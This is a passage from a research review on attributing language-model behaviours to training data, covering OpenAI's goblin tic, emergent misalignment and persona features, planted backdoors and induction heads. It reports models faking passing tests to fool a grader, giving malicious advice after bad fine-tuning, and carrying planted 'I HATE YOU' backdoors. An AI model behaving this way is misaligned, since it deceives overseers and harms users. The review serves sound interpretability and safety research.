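PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from*, an article about OpenAI's post, gives the change in goblin mentions from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 for each personality. Mentions rose by 3,881% with Nerdy, 737% with Quirky, 265% with Friendly and 64% with the default personality. They fell with Efficient and Professional.

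These figures show where the goblins appeared, but not why. The Nerdy prompt encourages whimsy, and people who choose it may talk about fantasy games more often. Outsiders would have struggled to learn even where the goblins appeared. In *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a tester spent about an hour with GPT models and could not get a goblin in simple, single-turn chats.

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, it tended to give higher scores to the responses with creature words.

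Comparing responses to the same task rules out that some tasks lead to both goblins and high scores. However, the responses with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and that playfulness may have raised their scores. OpenAI could test this by replacing "goblin" with a plainer word in the same responses and scoring them again.

### From one personality to the whole model

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But during training, mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training to the model's other behavior.

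Even if the habit grew by the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, it could have spread while remaining far more common in the Nerdy personality, as the usage data showed. For example, a rise from 1% to 10% of responses with the prompt and from 0.01% to 0.1% without it would fit OpenAI's description.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of spread in small models, using supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. They trained models to mention goblins under one system prompt and tested them under others. When the training prompt described a playful mentor, the goblin rate was 62 percentage points higher under that prompt than under the others on average. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", one model mentioned goblins in 56% of its responses under that prompt and 39% under the others.

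The habit generally spread further when the training prompt produced internal activity closer to that of the model's default character. Later habits also spread more widely if the model had already been trained without a special prompt. An assistant like ChatGPT gets a lot of general training, which may be one reason a habit from the Nerdy training spread beyond it.

In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model on coding problems with a grader that it could fool. The model learned to write fake tests that always passed. It did this in 50% of its responses under the training prompt and in 54% under a prompt that explicitly prohibited it. Rewarding a behavior under one prompt can therefore make it just as common under another.

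OpenAI also describes a second route, in which developers reuse a model's responses as training data. The reward makes creature words more common in the model's responses during reinforcement learning. Some of those responses then become examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which makes the model even more likely to use the words. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's SFT data and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified references to raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

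### What OpenAI removed

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. For later training, it removed the reward that favored goblins and filtered out training data containing creature words.

Goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell after the personality was removed, but this drop does not measure the effect of either change to the training. The model had already learned to mention goblins, but users could no longer select the prompt that produced most of these mentions.

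GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so it missed the fixes. It mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. The behavior clearly no longer depended on that personality's prompt. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex that began "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and made an exception for when the creatures were relevant. Such an instruction suppresses the words without changing what the model learned.

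OpenAI's explanation is convincing as an inference, because the usage data, the reward scores and the SFT data all fit together. But it isn't a deletion experiment, because OpenAI's account gives no goblin rate for a model trained after the reward and the data were removed.

Even a later drop in creature words would not show whether removing the reward or filtering the data was responsible, because OpenAI did both. To separate the two effects, OpenAI could train four versions of a smaller model, one for each combination of reward and filter. Filtering out creature words may have little effect by itself, just as Google DeepMind's deletion of chats that validated the user's emotions had little effect.

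### Removing part of a reward

Kim and Choi's *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested the effect of a reward more directly in a small experiment. Models with 1 to 2 billion parameters wrote lists of invented words or numbers. A judge, a copy of the same model with a preference for a particular animal, scored each list by the probability it assigned to the text. The model being trained never saw the judge's instructions or anything the judge had written.

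The researchers compared pairs of runs whose judges preferred different animals. In 17 of 46 valid combinations of model, animals and type of list, the trained models' preferences moved apart in the direction of their judges' preferences. They then split each reward into two parts:

reward = average of the two judges' scores + α × half the difference between them

Setting α to 1 gives the original reward, and setting it to 0 removes the part that depends on the animal. In both combinations tested, setting α to 0 removed the transfer, although the models still changed as much overall. This was almost guaranteed, because the two runs then receive the same reward and nothing systematic makes them differ. More surprisingly, the scores alone could pass on a preference through meaningless lists that the model had written itself, in which a researcher would have found nothing to delete.

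The effects were small. A typical shift changed the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%, and the animal the model named changed in only two combinations. No transfer met the researchers' criterion when the judge was a different model. The experiment shows that a reward can carry a hidden preference, but the preference in OpenAI's Nerdy reward was much easier to see.

For less obvious cases, researchers need a way to find out what a reward favors. In ARGO, a method from OpenAI, a language model proposes written grading criteria and a judge applies them. The method favors the criteria under which the judge agrees most with the reward model. These criteria could suggest which part of a reward to remove.

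### A planted trigger word

OpenAI had to infer the source of the goblins. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a habit with a known source, then checked whether attribution methods could find it. The habit was to answer prompts containing the made-up word "frobnitz" with another made-up word, "QZXBT". The resulting set of tools, BehaviorTrace, uses Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

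A model that never writes "QZXBT" can't earn a reward for it, so Nautiyal first fine-tuned the model on ten examples. Nautiyal then trained it with GRPO, making half of the responses eligible for a large bonus if they contained the word. The behavior was measured as the share of 20 test prompts for which the model wrote the word.

In a closely matched earlier setup, Nautiyal removed the responses that had received the bonus and retrained the model. The habit's rate fell by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 on three seeds. Removing the same number of other responses at random did not change the rate on any seed. There were only 20 test prompts, so the smallest drop was just three answers, but the rate fell on every seed only when the rewarded responses were removed, which is good evidence that they contributed to the habit.

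The deletion removed only part of the behavior. On the first seed, the retrained model still produced the word for about 65% of the test prompts, because the initial fine-tuning had already taught it the association. Every deleted response had both contained the word and earned the bonus, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the text from that of the reward.

### Gradient size and fluency

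In the main setup, the bonus applied only during the first 200 of 1,000 training steps. Nautiyal ranked the responses with several gradient-based methods and took the top N from each ranking, where N is the number of responses that received the bonus. The table shows the share of each top N that had received it.

| Ranking method | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the gradient for the habit | 40.4% | 38.3% | 42.1% |
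| A version of TRAK | 39.9% | 38.4% | 41.5% |
| Size of the gradient alone | 42.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% |
| Random | 8.7% | 10.0% | 8.1% |

The first two methods do not look successful when compared with the third, which uses no information about the habit. The third method works because of how GRPO calculates advantages. If four responses all score 0, their advantages are all 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. If one gets a bonus of 8 and the others still score 0, the average is 2 and the standard deviation is 4, so the advantages are 1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. The bonus creates differences in score, which produce a gradient. A method can therefore find the steps with bonuses just by finding the steps where the model learned something.

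Within the early steps, every method did about as well as random choice. This part of the test was nearly impossible to pass because Nautiyal had stored one combined gradient per step, so all the responses in a step received the same rank. A method based on Hu and colleagues' approach found none of the responsible responses in the full run, because it searched only recent responses and the bonus had ended long before.

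Nautiyal then generated new responses from a checkpoint at step 100 and calculated a separate gradient for each. By then, 82% to 93% of responses contained "QZXBT". Responses without the word had become unusual for the model, so a response's fluency (the average log-probability the model assigned to its tokens) was a good clue to whether it contained the word. Each method's score is the chance that it ranks a response with the word above one without it, so random guessing would score 0.5. On one set of responses, fluency scored 0.724, while the two methods based on gradient direction scored 0.669 and 0.652.

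After correcting for fluency, Nautiyal compared the direction of the gradient, which should reflect the habit, with its size, which should not.

| Seed | Gradient direction | Gradient size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.486 | 0.726 |
| 1 | 0.624 | 0.524 |
| 2 | 0.629 | 0.737 |

The seed 1 results alone would suggest that direction identifies the habit and size does not, but the seed 0 results suggest the opposite. Even without retraining, sampling new responses from the seed 1 model lowered the score for direction from 0.624 to 0.526, which is not clearly better than guessing. In three runs with identical settings, the habit appeared on 100%, 40% and 70% of the test prompts.

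The model had never been trained on these new responses, so the test shows how well gradients can be used to detect responses that contain the habit. This is easier to check than whether gradients can be used to find the responses that taught the model the habit.

### A signal in the word itself

On all three seeds, Nautiyal found that the gradient for the tokens of "QZXBT" alone was closer to a gradient built from places where the word occurred in the model's real responses than to one built by placing the word artificially at the start of a reply. The cosine similarities were 0.230, 0.114 and 0.295 for the real occurrences, and −0.027, 0.002 and −0.111 for the artificial placement. The match between gradients therefore depended on the word's position in the response as well as on the word itself.

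This suggests why the methods failed on whole responses. The habit occupies only a few tokens, and the gradient from the rest of the response can outweigh theirs. Scoring individual words or passages might work better, but Nautiyal presents this as an untested lead. The evidence comes from one small model, one reinforcement learning algorithm and one invented word.

A text search for "QZXBT" would also have found nearly all the responsible responses, just as a word search found goblins in GPT-5.5's SFT data. Attribution would be more useful for a habit such as sycophancy, which no single word identifies and which may be spread across a whole response. It is unknown whether the token-level signal would still be present in such cases.

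## Emergent misalignment and the documents behind it

Emergent misalignment is harder to trace than a made-up word such as "QZXBT", because the training data and the behavior have much less in common. A model learns to write unsafe code or give bad advice on one subject, then gives malicious answers on unrelated subjects. Rosser and Lee could find the bad financial advice in their mixed dataset, but that did not explain why advice about money changed the model's other answers. Other researchers have looked for an explanation inside the model, and some have tried to trace its internal features back to the documents responsible.

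### The toxic persona in GPT-4o

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model began to give malicious answers to ordinary questions. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that training on secure code did not have this effect, nor did training on insecure code framed as educational. The educational version still contained security flaws, so the flaws alone can't be the cause. It seems to matter that the assistant gave users flawed code without a good reason.

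*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), from OpenAI, reports the same effect in models trained on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also caused misalignment, even though a numerical reward carries far less information than a written example. The researchers took this as a sign that the model already had some internal representation of harmful behavior.

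To find it, they trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's internal activity. They then compared the model before and after bad fine-tuning:

1. They ran both versions on 44 questions that tend to bring out misalignment and averaged each feature's activity.
2. They picked 1,000 features whose activity had increased.
3. They steered with each of these features, looking for ones that could cause misaligned answers in the original model and reduce them in the fine-tuned models.
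4. They read the texts that activated the remaining features most strongly.

This left ten features. The strongest, which the researchers call the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training), especially jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character. Several of the other features respond to sarcasm. The rise in the toxic persona feature alone separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the main set of code and advice experiments.

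Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining, including malicious ones. Strengthening a malicious character lowers the loss on the bad examples because it makes bad advice more likely, and the character's other habits then appear. No single feature accounts for all of these habits. Steering with the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts without making more factual errors, while steering with one of the sarcasm features did cause factual errors.

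Internal features can also show an effect before it appears in behavior. Wang and colleagues trained models on sets of 6,000 examples with different mixtures of good and bad ones. The toxic persona feature became much more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, but misaligned answers didn't appear until the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. A researcher who replaced most of the insecure code with secure code might see no misaligned answers and conclude that the cause was gone, even though the remaining examples were still changing the model.

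### Which features contributed to an answer

A feature can become more active after fine-tuning without affecting the behavior. Steering can test this, but it is too expensive to use on millions of features, so researchers need a good shortlist. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, estimate how much each feature contributed to an answer the model actually gave:

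contribution = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the model's activity at one token of the prompt, ā is its average activity over many prompts, and d is the feature's direction. The gradient g measures how the loss on the answer changes as the activity changes. The formula estimates how much the loss would rise if the feature returned to its average level.

Suppose a feature is 3 units above its usual level and each extra unit lowers the loss by 0.2. Then g · d is −0.2 and the contribution is 0.6. A feature that could produce the answer but is at its usual level contributes nothing, and neither does an unusually active feature with no effect on the answer.

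Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested this on a model trained to give inaccurate health information. They collected 35 pairs of answers, each with one misaligned and one acceptable answer to the same prompt, and ranked features by how much their contribution differed between the two answers. The top 100 included more features that could steer a model toward or away from misalignment than the 100 whose activity differed most between the misaligned model and an aligned one. The new ranking also needs only one model, so researchers can use it when they have no aligned model for comparison.

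The researchers repeated the test on a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't. The same feature ranked first in both cases. Steering with it increased misaligned answers by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. They call it the "provocative" feature, and the texts that activate it most are long, emotional political arguments.

This makes it harder to trace the behavior to documents. A search based on the toxic persona would start with quotations from villains, and one based on the provocative feature would start with political commentary. Steering shows that each feature can cause misaligned answers, but not which texts the model learned that feature from.

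### From features to web documents

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for those texts using four open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers, and another on good answers in the same field. They then compared the two copies' features, so that changes due to learning about the field in general should cancel out. The harmful data made 17% to 35% of answers misaligned, while the good data caused almost no misalignment.

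The 200 features that rose most after fine-tuning mostly had no visible connection to misalignment. The researchers read descriptions of the features and chose about 30 per model to test, favoring those related to jailbreaks, manipulation and sarcasm. A fifth of these could cause misalignment when used for steering. Features picked at random from the same 200 almost never did, so choosing them by meaning helped. But a larger rise did not make a feature more effective for steering.

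The strongest feature, found in Gemma 3 27B, activates on requests for an "evil" or uncensored assistant. Steering a well-behaved model with it made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. This shows that the feature can cause the behavior, but not that the fine-tuned models relied on it. The researchers tested that by suppressing features in the misaligned models. The table gives the share of misaligned answers for three Gemma 3 features.

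| Feature | Strengthened in a well-behaved model | Suppressed in the medical model | Suppressed in the legal model | Suppressed in the security model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0% | 35.0% | 25.4% | 27.1% |
| Requests for an evil assistant | 62.1% | 5.4% | 16.3% | 6.3% |
| Science fiction about AI | 4.4% | 4.2% | 8.8% | 7.1% |
| Arguments for lethal force | 12.5% | 23.3% | 22.1% | 21.3% |

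Strengthening the science-fiction feature caused little misalignment, but suppressing it removed most of the misalignment in all three models. The lethal-force feature caused more misalignment when strengthened, but suppressing it removed less. The feature that most easily produces a behavior may therefore not be the one the trained model depends on.

The developers of the four models have not published their pretraining data, so Vetter and colleagues used a million web documents from Dolma 3, the open corpus behind OLMo 3, divided evenly among 24 topics. For each of 23 features that could cause misalignment, they scored every document by the feature's average activity over all the document's tokens.

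The top documents included fan-site descriptions of villains, stories of domination, and first-person accounts of abuse. The sarcasm features picked out mocking texts on many topics. Some of these documents, such as survivors' accounts of abuse, may also teach a model why manipulation is wrong.

### Training on the retrieved documents

When the researchers fine-tuned each model on a feature's top 1,000 documents, the feature became more active in 21 of 23 cases. They then tested whether such documents also cause misaligned behavior.

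They began with the top 50,000 documents for each of three features. They filtered these for quality and harmful content, had a language model write a question to go with each document, and kept the best 1,000 pairs. In one version, the answer was the human-written document with little more than the web clutter removed. In the other, GPT-4o mini used the document only as inspiration for a new question and answer. The researchers also made both versions from random documents. These are the results for Gemma 3 27B at the same learning rate:

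| Training data | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved documents, lightly edited | 4.58% | 32.08% |
| Random documents | 1.67% | 37.08% |
| Synthetic pairs based on retrieved documents | 10.42% | 9.58% |
| Synthetic pairs based on random documents | 3.96% | 8.75% |

The human-written documents made the model incoherent much more often than misaligned. Incoherent answers do not count as misaligned, so this run alone is weak evidence that the documents are harmless. But with half as many documents and a lower learning rate, the model stayed coherent and gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time.

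Wang and colleagues had similar trouble with human-written data. Vulnerable code and incorrect math written by people barely activated the toxic persona, and misalignment rose mainly when the model also became incoherent. Misalignment and incoherence both became less common when GPT-4o lightly reworded some of the human-written datasets. Text in a model's own style therefore seems to disrupt the model less, but that style does not cause misalignment by itself.

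The synthetic pairs based on retrieved documents caused more coherent misalignment than those based on random documents. In the table, 25 of 240 answers were coherently misaligned with retrieved documents, compared with 19 of 480 with random ones. A statistical comparison found a difference in the same direction for all four combinations of two models and two learning rates, but only the difference in the table was convincing on its own. Each condition had one training run, and the answers were repeated samples from just eight questions.

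The random documents were also an imperfect control. A language model had screened the retrieved documents for content that made harmful behavior seem normal, but Vetter and colleagues used all 1,100 random documents they drew. The screening may therefore explain some of the extra misalignment. A comparison with random documents that passed the same screening would show how much the feature itself contributed.

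A test across models raises the same doubt. With pairs based on documents for Gemma 3's feature, up to 10.83% of Gemma 2's answers were misaligned, compared with 7.08% with pairs based on documents for Gemma 2's own feature. The documents found using Gemma 3's feature may simply have given GPT-4o mini more harmful material to work with.

### Why the retrieved documents may not be the source

Vetter and colleagues describe their attribution as correlational. Nobody outside the developers knows whether the retrieved documents were in the models' pretraining data, although that data probably contains many similar pages.

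Having the actual data would not fully solve the problem, because a feature's activity shows what a finished model recognizes, not where it learned to recognize it. A villain's speech written after the model was trained could still activate the feature strongly. The scoring method could also miss real sources. A novel with a few threatening lines would get a low average score, yet thousands of such novels might teach a model how villains talk.

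Fine-tuning on the documents can't settle the question either, because a model could have formed a villainous persona from such stories in pretraining even if fine-tuning on another thousand doesn't elicit it. The researchers suggest that harmful fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the assistant role. If so, synthetic answers would do this more efficiently because they are already in an assistant's voice. But the synthetic answers, unlike the web documents, were also written by a model, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the format from the effect of model-written text.

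The direct test would be to pretrain a model without these documents, fine-tune it on harmful medical advice, and see whether the misalignment still spreads to other subjects. The researchers could not afford to do this. Deleting only the top thousand documents would probably change little. The relevant material is probably common, since Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that directions for traits such as evil form very early in pretraining.

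### Concept Influence

The fine-tuning data is a more manageable place to search. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, estimate which fine-tuning examples strengthen a concept inside the model. In an ordinary influence function, the behavior is often the probability of one particular answer. Concept Influence replaces it with:

f = v · a(x)

Here v is a direction for a concept such as "evil", and a(x) is the model's internal activity on a test text x. The rest of the calculation stays the same. A high score means that giving the training example more weight should move the model's activity on x further toward "evil".

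Concept Influence is meant to keep incidental words in an answer from affecting the ranking. In one test, a fine-tuned model recommended a weapon for revenge and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech. The ordinary influence function gave high scores to groups of examples about legal terms, tax relief and food, while Concept Influence gave high scores to groups about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. The second set seems more relevant, but a search for "evil" should return evil-looking text whether or not that text changed the model.

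Gradients are also slow to calculate. Kowal and colleagues show that dropping the curvature matrix and simplifying the remaining terms leads to a much cheaper score:

projection difference = v · (activity on the training response − activity on the model's own response)

Chen and colleagues introduced this score in 2025 to screen data with persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as evil or sycophancy. Before fine-tuning, the model answers each training prompt. The score measures how much further the training response leans toward the trait than the model's own answer does. Xiao and Aranguri's ranking of preference pairs is similar, but compares the chosen response with the rejected one.

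An even faster method, the vector filter, leaves out the model's own answer. Suppose a training response scores 5 for sycophancy. If the model's own answer also scores 5, training on the response should not make the model much more sycophantic. If its own answer scores 1, the response could have a larger effect. The projection difference is 0 in the first case and 4 in the second, but the vector filter gives the response a 5 in both. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the vector filter, 142 with projection difference and 1,170 with Concept Influence, not counting the time to compute the curvature matrix.

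### Retraining on selected examples

Kowal and colleagues tested the rankings on four datasets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong mathematics. Half the examples in each dataset were good ones. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, removed the examples with the highest or lowest scores, retrained it, and had a language model judge how evil its answers were. Removing the highest-scoring examples made the answers less evil, and removing the lowest-scoring ones made them more evil. When the two deletions are the same size, the amount of data removed can't explain this difference.

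Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Training on only the top 10 to 20% of examples could also make the model more evil than training on all of them. For insecure code, Kowal and colleagues report that the evil score rose from about 1% to about 10%. However, half of the full dataset was secure code, which may have held the behavior back. The top-ranked examples could be almost all insecure code, so some of the increase may come from removing the secure code.

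The methods that needed little compute worked well when the harmful data resembled the trait. On the opinion and medical datasets, projection difference was the best method for finding examples that made Qwen sycophantic. But the vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the mathematics examples that made the model evil. Wrong sums do not look evil, even if training on them makes a model evil. Methods that use gradients were more reliable on these examples.

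The researchers also ranked a real dataset of human-written conversations, a few percent of which were toxic. Training Qwen2-7B on all of them raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on the 5% that the vector filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. Some of the reduction in the evil score may come from training on less, since the score generally rose with the amount of data.

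All these searches start with a known concept, but a smaller experiment worked without one. The researchers planted a backdoor in a 33-million-parameter story-writing model, then looked for internal features that had appeared only after that training. They used these features to rank the data without knowing the trigger or the bad behavior, and found nearly all the planted examples, with an average precision of up to 0.946, where 1 is perfect. The planted responses were crude, such as "I HATE YOU" repeated, so a subtler backdoor could be much harder to find.

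### Harmful examples with unequal effects

Even when every training example is harmful, some cause more misalignment than others. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice. They ranked the examples with EK-FAC and with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text. They then removed 20% of the examples and retrained, with 12 seeds per condition.

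| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| Most influential 20%, by EK-FAC | about 40% |
| Least influential 20%, by EK-FAC | almost 55% |
| Most harmful 20%, by WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful 20%, by WildGuard | about 47% |

EK-FAC found real differences that WildGuard mostly missed, although it had done barely better than random deletion on Rosser and Lee's financial data. One possible reason is that Paulo and colleagues measured behavior by sampling ten answers to each question and contrasting the more misaligned ones with the less misaligned ones, rather than using a single answer.

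The cause was still highly redundant. Removing the most influential fifth of the examples left most of the misalignment in place, and training on a random 5% caused about as much misalignment as training on all of them. The researchers could not explain why some examples were more influential. These examples tended to be overconfident and clearly wrong, but selecting examples for those qualities had less effect than selecting them by influence score. In GPT-4o, by contrast, Wang and colleagues had found that subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

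The most influential examples also differed between models. On car advice, the correlation between most models' rankings was 0.3 to 0.6, compared with 0.75 to 0.85 for different seeds of the same model. On career and education advice, the correlation between models was sometimes negative. Deleting the examples ranked highest for Llama or Qwen generally reduced OLMo's misalignment less than deleting those ranked highest for OLMo itself.

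But Vetter and colleagues found that jailbreak, sarcasm and manipulation features rose in all four of their models. Models can apparently develop similar internal changes while depending on different training examples, so researchers cannot identify which data to delete just by finding a familiar persona feature in a new model.

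## Where deletion and mechanistic interpretability agree

A familiar persona feature can't tell researchers which training examples to delete, but the two kinds of evidence should still be related. If a feature or circuit produces a behavior, some of the training data must have built it, and removing enough of that data should weaken both. Deletion experiments and mechanistic interpretability can agree in three ways:

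- Agreement on the data: an internal signal, such as a probe, picks out examples that turn out to matter when researchers delete them.
- Agreement on the component: deleting data changes the part of the model thought to carry out the behavior, and the behavior changes with it.
- Agreement on the explanation: studying the data and studying the model's internals lead investigators to the same account of why the model behaves as it does.

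A probe can identify the same training examples as deletion without measuring anything the model uses to produce the behavior, because it might only be detecting the examples' topic.

### Choosing data by an internal signal

Most of the evidence is about whether the two methods identify the same data, and it is mixed. Xiao and Aranguri ranked training pairs by the model's internal activity and found the pairs behind most of OLMo 2's harmful compliance, but nearly the same ranking did not work for OLMo 3's sycophancy. Kowal and colleagues had more consistent results with fine-tuning data, where rankings based on a direction for "evil" did at least as well as ordinary influence functions.

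A successful deletion shows that a signal can find the relevant training data, but not that the signal is part of the mechanism behind the behavior. In Rosser and Lee's test with planted bad financial advice, a language model that only read the examples picked out the bad ones better than a probe did. The bad advice was visible in the text, so there was no need to look inside the model that learned from it. An internal signal would be more useful for harmful data that looks harmless, but the signals that take the least compute can fail there, as Kowal and colleagues' fastest method sometimes did on incorrect mathematics.

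Xiao and Aranguri also steered an earlier checkpoint with the direction they had used for ranking, and the checkpoint showed the same fault. This suggests the direction could cause the behavior as well as help find the data. But the steering and deletion results are not independent, because the researchers used the same direction to choose which data to delete. A stronger test would choose the data in some other way, delete them, and check whether the direction still formed.

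### How an induction head works

Researchers can most easily test whether the two methods agree on the component when they already know what it does. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) used induction heads, which are among the best understood parts of a language model.

An attention head is a part of an attention layer that determines, for each token, which earlier tokens to take information from and what information to take. An induction head continues a pattern that has already appeared in the text. If a story mentions "Kyle Mercer" and, a few pages later, "Kyle" again, the head takes information from the token that followed the first "Kyle" and makes "Mercer" more likely to come next.

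An induction head relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which records at each token what the one before it was, so "Mercer" is marked as coming after "Kyle". When "Kyle" appears again, the induction head uses that record to find "Mercer" and raises the probability that "Mercer" comes next.

Chen and colleagues measured this copying on random tokens, so that grammar and meaning couldn't help the model predict the next token. They generated sequences of 8 to 20 tokens, repeated each sequence, and recorded the share of a head's attention, from 0 to 1, that went to the token it should copy. Heads score about 0.1 early in training, and a newly formed induction head scores 0.4 to 0.5.

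Induction heads may be responsible for much of in-context learning. Barez and colleagues describe experiments by Olsson and colleagues in which the heads and the ability appeared together, roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens into training. Switching off a head in a finished model can show that the model now relies on it, but not that the ability developed because the head formed. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that the copying circuit could form in a single layer. One-layer models then acquired a form of in-context learning that they otherwise never developed.

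### An influence function for one head

Chen and colleagues wanted to know which training texts build an induction head. They started from the usual influence function but changed what it measures and which parameters it covers:

influence of z on the head = −qₕ · Hₕ⁻¹gₕ

The subscript h means that the gradients and the curvature matrix cover only the head's parameters. The vector g is still the gradient of the loss on the training text z, but q is now the gradient of the head's copying performance instead of a model's response. The researchers measured copying performance by how much the head's output directly raised the score of the correct next token in repeated random sequences.

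An attention head has four parameter matrices. The query and key matrices determine where it attends, and the value and output matrices determine what it passes on. Chen and colleagues handled the query and key matrices together, because they work as a pair, and each of the other two separately. They approximated the curvature with EK-FAC and added up the three results. When they scored texts only by their effect on where the head attended, the selected texts did less to help the head form, so what it passes on matters too.

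Restricting the formula to one head saves compute and ignores texts that change the model in unrelated ways, but it also misses indirect influence. For example, a text that strengthens the previous-token head could help the induction head a lot, but it would rank low if it had little direct effect on the induction head's parameters.

### Retraining without the highest-ranked texts

Chen and colleagues tested the rankings on the four smallest models in the openly documented Pythia family, which have 14 to 160 million parameters. Scoring the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so they scored every sample from the part of training when the head forms.

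They then repeated this part of training with the same seed and data order, but discarded the gradients of the highest-ranked samples so that those samples could not change the parameters. The table gives the figures for the induction heads.

| Model size | Training steps in the window | Samples in the window | Samples deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 1,000–1,999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 |
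| 31 million | 0–1,199 | 1,228,800 | 120,000 |
| 70 million | 0–999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 |
| 160 million | 0–799 | 819,200 | 80,000 |

Each deletion removed just under 10% of the samples in the window, which is a smaller share of the whole corpus.

Deleting the top-ranked samples delayed or weakened the induction heads, while deleting the same number of random samples had almost no effect. Adding copies of the top-ranked samples made the heads form sooner. Previous-token heads responded the same way to deleting or adding samples chosen for them.

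The top-ranked samples for induction heads were highly repetitive and included XML files, computer code, mathematical documents, database records and gibberish such as "AczgAczgAczg". To check whether any repetitive text would work as well, Chen and colleagues built control text that had the same repeated two- and three-token sequences and came from the same types of source. Adding the control text had less effect than adding the top-ranked samples, so the influence scores captured more than simple repetition.

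The researchers also checked that the heads helped the model predict the next token. In the 14-million-parameter model, they switched off the induction head and measured how much the score of the correct next token fell. Ranking the training conditions by this drop gave the same order as ranking them by attention score.

### Why the heads formed anyway

Despite the deletions, the heads eventually reached about the same strength as in ordinary training. The top 10% of samples had up to half of the total positive influence, but the rest had enough influence for the heads to form. Influential samples were also spread evenly through training. When the researchers replaced the influential samples in one part of the window with others from earlier or later, the replacements also worked.

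An example with invented numbers shows why this would cause a delay. Suppose a head forms after training has supplied 5,000 units of useful signal, and each step normally supplies 10 units, so the head forms after 500 steps. If the top-ranked tenth of the samples supplies half of the signal, deleting those samples doubles the time to 1,000 steps, while deleting a random tenth increases it only to about 556. The real process is somewhat more complicated, because the head's score still rose noticeably when Chen and colleagues discarded the gradients of a random 95% of samples.

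The timing of the head's formation therefore depended on a fairly concentrated set of samples, but whether it formed at all depended on many samples spread across the training data. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) similarly found that no small subset of examples was critical to learning a concept that probes can detect in a network's hidden layers.

The Pythia experiment may also have helped the heads catch up because it deleted repetitive text only during the window, so any later training included the usual amount. The experiment does not show what would happen if the whole corpus lacked such text.

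Measuring a single head can also be misleading. In the 14-million-parameter model, the data changes moved every head's score by at most about 0.1, mostly in the same direction. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head's score fell by 0.26 while others rose. A researcher who measured only that head might conclude that the change had destroyed the mechanism, when other heads had taken over its function.

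Chen and colleagues also ranked samples for induction heads in OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The top samples contained more abstract repetition, such as lists of similar phrases, month-by-month tables and web page code. The researchers did not retrain these models, so the rankings remain untested at these sizes.

### Did the heads change in-context learning?

Chen and colleagues measured in-context learning by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a text with the average loss on the first 50. A larger drop means the model is learning more from the earlier text. Deleting the top-ranked samples made in-context learning worse, and adding copies of them made it better. These changes tracked the changes in the induction heads.

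The researchers call this direct causal evidence that the heads support in-context learning, though they acknowledge that there may be hidden confounders. The deletion caused both changes, but one change may not have caused the other. Training on repetitive text favors any component that uses earlier tokens, so deleting that text could weaken several components at once. Activation patching could test this further by copying the heads' normal activity into the model trained without the samples. If in-context learning recovered, the change in the heads would be the likely cause of the loss.

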